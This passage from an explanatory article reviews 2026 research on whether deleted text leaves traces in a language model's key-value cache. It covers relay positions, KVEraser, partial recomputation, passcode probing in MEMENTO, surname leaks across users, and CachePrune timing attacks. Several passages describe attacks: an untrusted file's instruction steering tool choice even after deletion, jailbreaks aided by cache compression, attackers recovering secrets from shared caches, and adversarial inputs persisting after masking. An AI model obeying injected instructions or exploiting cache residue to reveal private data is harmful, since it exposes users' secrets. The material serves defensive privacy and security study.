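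Deleting the file was less effective than leaving it in place and telling the model to ignore it. With the file still in the cache, the model could perhaps connect the file's instruction to its source and discount it. After deletion, the relay positions may have kept the preference for a tool without the evidence that it came from an untrusted file. Ni and Lao proposed a similar explanation for jailbreaks that became more successful when a compressed cache dropped the harmful words. If this explanation is right, the model could be more likely to follow a malicious instruction that is dampened too late than one it is warned about.

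These results fit the earlier finding that zeroing the trigger's entries only in Gaperon-8B's late layers didn't stop the switch to French. They also resemble the result from the image generator, which still drew glasses after researchers zeroed the word "glasses". In both cases, other positions already held the information.

### Replacing the span instead of deleting it

KVEraser replaces the span's keys and values and leaves the suffix unchanged. A small set of extra weights, trained on top of the frozen model, computes a replacement for every entry from the span and the prefix's cache. The replacements take up as many positions as the original span, so the suffix doesn't have to move.

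The replacement has to do more than remove the direct route from the span. It also has to cancel what the suffix has already absorbed. For a single head, Li and colleagues describe the aim roughly as

replacement's contribution ≈ clean suffix's contribution − actual suffix's contribution

Suppose the suffix's entries add 0.3 to the score of "larkspur" and would add nothing if the model had never read the name. The replacement should then contribute −0.3. This is only a rough guide, because the softmax makes all the attention weights depend on one another. The researchers therefore trained the system on its final output. They generated an answer **a** from the prompt without the span and minimised

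−Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | edited cache, question, earlier words of the answer)

For the first training stage, they built 80,000 examples by inserting passages on related subjects into Wikipedia documents. The model had to find the text next to a given phrase, and sometimes that text was on the other side of the deleted passage. Other phrases were elsewhere in the document, so the system couldn't succeed by damaging everything near the edit. The second stage used about 11,500 examples of the three tasks.

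With Qwen3-8B, KVEraser answered nearly all the needle prompts correctly and scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on three question-answering datasets that it hadn't trained on. As the input grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, its running time on the needle test rose by 29.6%, while the time for full recomputation rose 17.6-fold. A version trained on spans of up to 100 tokens lost little accuracy on spans of 1,000 tokens, scoring 0.78 instead of 0.80.

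However, the suffix still contains information from the span. In all 14 of KVEraser's failures on tool selection, the model chose the deleted tool, and in about half of the 94 failures on question answering, it relied on the deleted passage. KVEraser counteracts this information instead of removing it, which is harder to guarantee. The attention weights on the suffix differ between questions, so each question needs a somewhat different correction. A replacement that works for ordinary questions about the memo might fail when someone asks for the first letter of the project's name.

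KVEraser also requires the span's location as input, and Li and colleagues leave detection to other software. They test only one continuous span at a time, so they haven't studied what happens when a threshold flags twenty scattered mentions of "Larkspur".

### Recomputing only part of the suffix

In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the needle test on five models and asked how much of the suffix the software has to recompute. Their method scores each suffix token by its similarity to the words of the question. It then groups the tokens into sentences or paragraphs and recomputes the highest-scoring groups until it reaches a fixed budget.

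The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 96 cases. The three middle columns are for methods that each recompute 2% of the suffix but choose that 2% differently.

| Model | Deletion only | 2%, random passages | 2%, tokens that attended most to the span | 2%, passages related to the question | Whole suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.5 | 16.7 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
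| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 2.1 | 52.1 | 90.6 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11.5 | 18.8 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68.8 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

Deletion alone did badly on four of the five models. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest, did much better, but size can't be the whole explanation because Llama-3.3-70B scored lower than the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Recomputing random passages hardly helped, so the damage that affects the answer must be concentrated in a few places. The sentence with the remaining number is probably one of them. It contains the key from the question, and the model computed its entries while it could still attend to the deleted sentence, which contained the same key.

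The fourth column is the most relevant to relay positions, because the tokens that attended most to the span may well have absorbed its content. Recomputing just the 2% of the suffix that attended most to the span fixed most answers in every model except Llama-3.3-70B, where it fixed about half. With 10% recomputed, all five models scored between 94.8% and 100%. An operator who records attention to the flagged tokens might therefore find many of the relays that matter for a given answer, although fast attention kernels don't store attention weights.

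The tokens whose cache entries change most aren't always the ones the answer depends on. Yu and colleagues also compared the cache after deletion with a fully recomputed one and refreshed the 2% of positions that differed most. Llama-3.3-70B then answered 60.4% of questions correctly, compared with 90.6% when they refreshed passages related to the question.

The needle test makes deletion look worse than it would in ordinary use, because the deleted sentence competes directly with the answer. Yu and colleagues also inserted irrelevant passages into the documents for 400 real questions, without first checking whether the passages changed the answers. They placed each passage in three positions, which gave 1,200 cases per model. After deletion, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 41.7% correctly, compared with 43.3% when it processed the clean document from scratch. Llama-3.3-70B answered 54.7% correctly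 after deletion and 57.0% from scratch.

A loss of about two percentage points may be acceptable to a company that wants to remove an outdated canteen menu. But this average is the wrong measure when the secret is the project's name, because most questions about a document don't depend on the name and would get the same answer whether or not it had leaked. Someone who wants the name will ask the few questions that do depend on it.

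Partial recomputation has the same weakness. A recomputed token can still attend to earlier suffix tokens whose entries the software didn't refresh, and may pick up the deleted content from them. Tokens in later questions can also attend to the unrefreshed entries. Yu and colleagues warn that a repaired cache may retain deleted information, and that correct answers don't prove erasure. They advise anyone who must remove confidential data to use a separately validated security mechanism.

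Their results also show why an operator should measure how much answers vary between two clean runs before attributing a small difference to leakage. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, recomputing the suffix on top of the stored prefix gave 95.8% on the needle test, while processing the whole edited prompt from scratch gave 99.0%. Neither cache contains anything from the span, but the two calculations round numbers differently.

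### Reasoning that stays useful after masking

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *MEMENTO* that information left in the suffix, which was a problem in the previous experiments, can also help a model. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then removes the block from the cache to save memory, and the model continues from the summaries. In the training data, an average block has about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194.

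The model computes each summary's keys and values while it can still attend to the full block. To test whether these hold information beyond the summary's words, the researchers kept each summary's text but recomputed its keys and values without the block. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

Recomputing the entries left the words unchanged, so the drop of 15.3 percentage points must come from the entries themselves. The drop is too large to be sampling noise, since the lower figure comes from 240 attempts. But it may overstate how much useful information the entries held, because the model had trained only with summaries that had attended to their blocks. A model trained with recomputed summaries might have shown a smaller drop.

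In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues tested for specific content. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of a reasoning trace and trained a small neural network to predict each digit from the keys and values of a later summary. Guessing would get each digit right 10% of the time.

| Summary examined | Could it read the passcode's block? | Digits correct, Qwen3-8B | Digits correct, Qwen3-32B |
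|---|---|---|---|
| First | No, it came before the block | 10% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | No, the software had already masked the block | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The text of the second summary was unrelated to the passcode, yet its entries revealed about two-thirds of the digits. The third summary could never attend to the block that contained the passcode, so it must have picked up the digits indirectly, most likely from the second summary.

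At 26.7% accuracy per digit, the network would guess the whole passcode correctly about once in 740 attempts if the digits were independent, compared with once in 100,000 by chance. That could greatly shorten a search for the passcode, though it isn't enough to read it directly. The researchers trained a separate network to extract the digits, so the experiment doesn't show that the language model itself could state them.

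The leak was much stronger in deep layers. In Qwen3-8B, the third summary's entries revealed 10.8% of the digits at the fourth layer, which is close to chance, and 26.5% at the last layer. An operator who probes only an early layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the cache is clean.

Kontonis and colleagues found the same pattern in a four-layer model trained on artificial data. The signal weakened with distance but was still detectable seven summaries later. It also stayed constant during training while the model got better at its task, which suggests that the leak comes from how attention works rather than from something the model learned.

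Memento also illustrates a limit of recomputation, which removes what a summary's entries absorbed from the block but not what the summary says in words. The suffix in Li and colleagues' tests was fixed text that didn't depend on the span, but in a real conversation it includes the model's own replies. If a reply mentions "the project named after a blue flower", recomputation would process that phrase again and preserve the clue. The operator would also have to delete or regenerate everything the model wrote while the name was readable.

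### A name that leaked from a different segment

Companies often want to reuse a document's cache for several users. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (*KV-Repurpose*, 2026) built a test system that stores a document's cache entries separately so they can follow a different introduction each time. While developing it, they noticed that the model sometimes repeated information from an earlier user's introduction.

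To measure this, they gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B a prompt that began with "My name is" and one of 100 common American and Japanese surnames, followed by a document. They stored only the entries that came after the name, then loaded them into a new prompt without the name and asked the model to state it. For 35 of the 100 names, the model gave the right name in at least one of three attempts. It never gave the right name when the original prompt contained no name.

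This experiment is the closest of these to the Larkspur case, because the model stated a private name that it could no longer read, but its setup also favoured a leak. The first prompt asked the model to recall the name, and the published template places that request inside the stored segment. The words of the request could therefore have collected the name, as the words of a question do. A paragraph about the canteen would be less likely to make the model look up the name. Counting the best of three attempts also raises the figure, and the rate per attempt could be anywhere from 12% to 35%.

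Ikeda and colleagues responded by changing their system to build each document's cache in a separate run with no user's text in front of it. Removing that text before the model reads the document avoids the problem without having to find any relays.

*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, but it measures something different. Some services speed up responses by sharing cache entries between users. An attacker can send a guess and time the reply, because a fast reply suggests that someone else has already sent the same text. CachePrune uses software to find sensitive tokens, such as names and account numbers, and shares only the entries for the remaining text.

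In tests with 200 examples from each of three datasets, the attacker couldn't recover any marked token directly from these signals. The researchers then let the attacker guess the missing words from the text that could still be shared. On average, this recovered 2.2% of the sensitive tokens exactly and 6.4% in meaning, as judged by a language model.

The attacker in this test saw words, not cache entries. In the Larkspur memo, it would try to complete "Our secret project has the name ___" from the surrounding sentences, which is hard because they don't determine the name. Ikeda and colleagues loaded the shared entries into a model and asked for the missing word, but this test didn't. Wu and colleagues also exclude attackers who can see the entries.

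The low recovery rates therefore don't show that the shared entries are free of sensitive content. CachePrune probably reduces the risk, because it favors segments whose tokens attend mostly to one another and by default recomputes 25% of a segment's tokens when it reuses the segment. The entries for the other 75% still come from a run in which the model could read the sensitive tokens. Loading these entries and asking a model for the missing words would show how much sensitive content remains.

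The leaks in these experiments came from text that wasn't designed to leave a trace in the cache. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) report that an attacker can make adversarial input keep its influence after the input is masked. This doesn't happen by default, and the influence vanishes when the cache is built from clean input. An operator who faces deliberate attacks therefore can't rely on leakage rates measured with ordinary documents, and has a stronger reason to use full recomputation.
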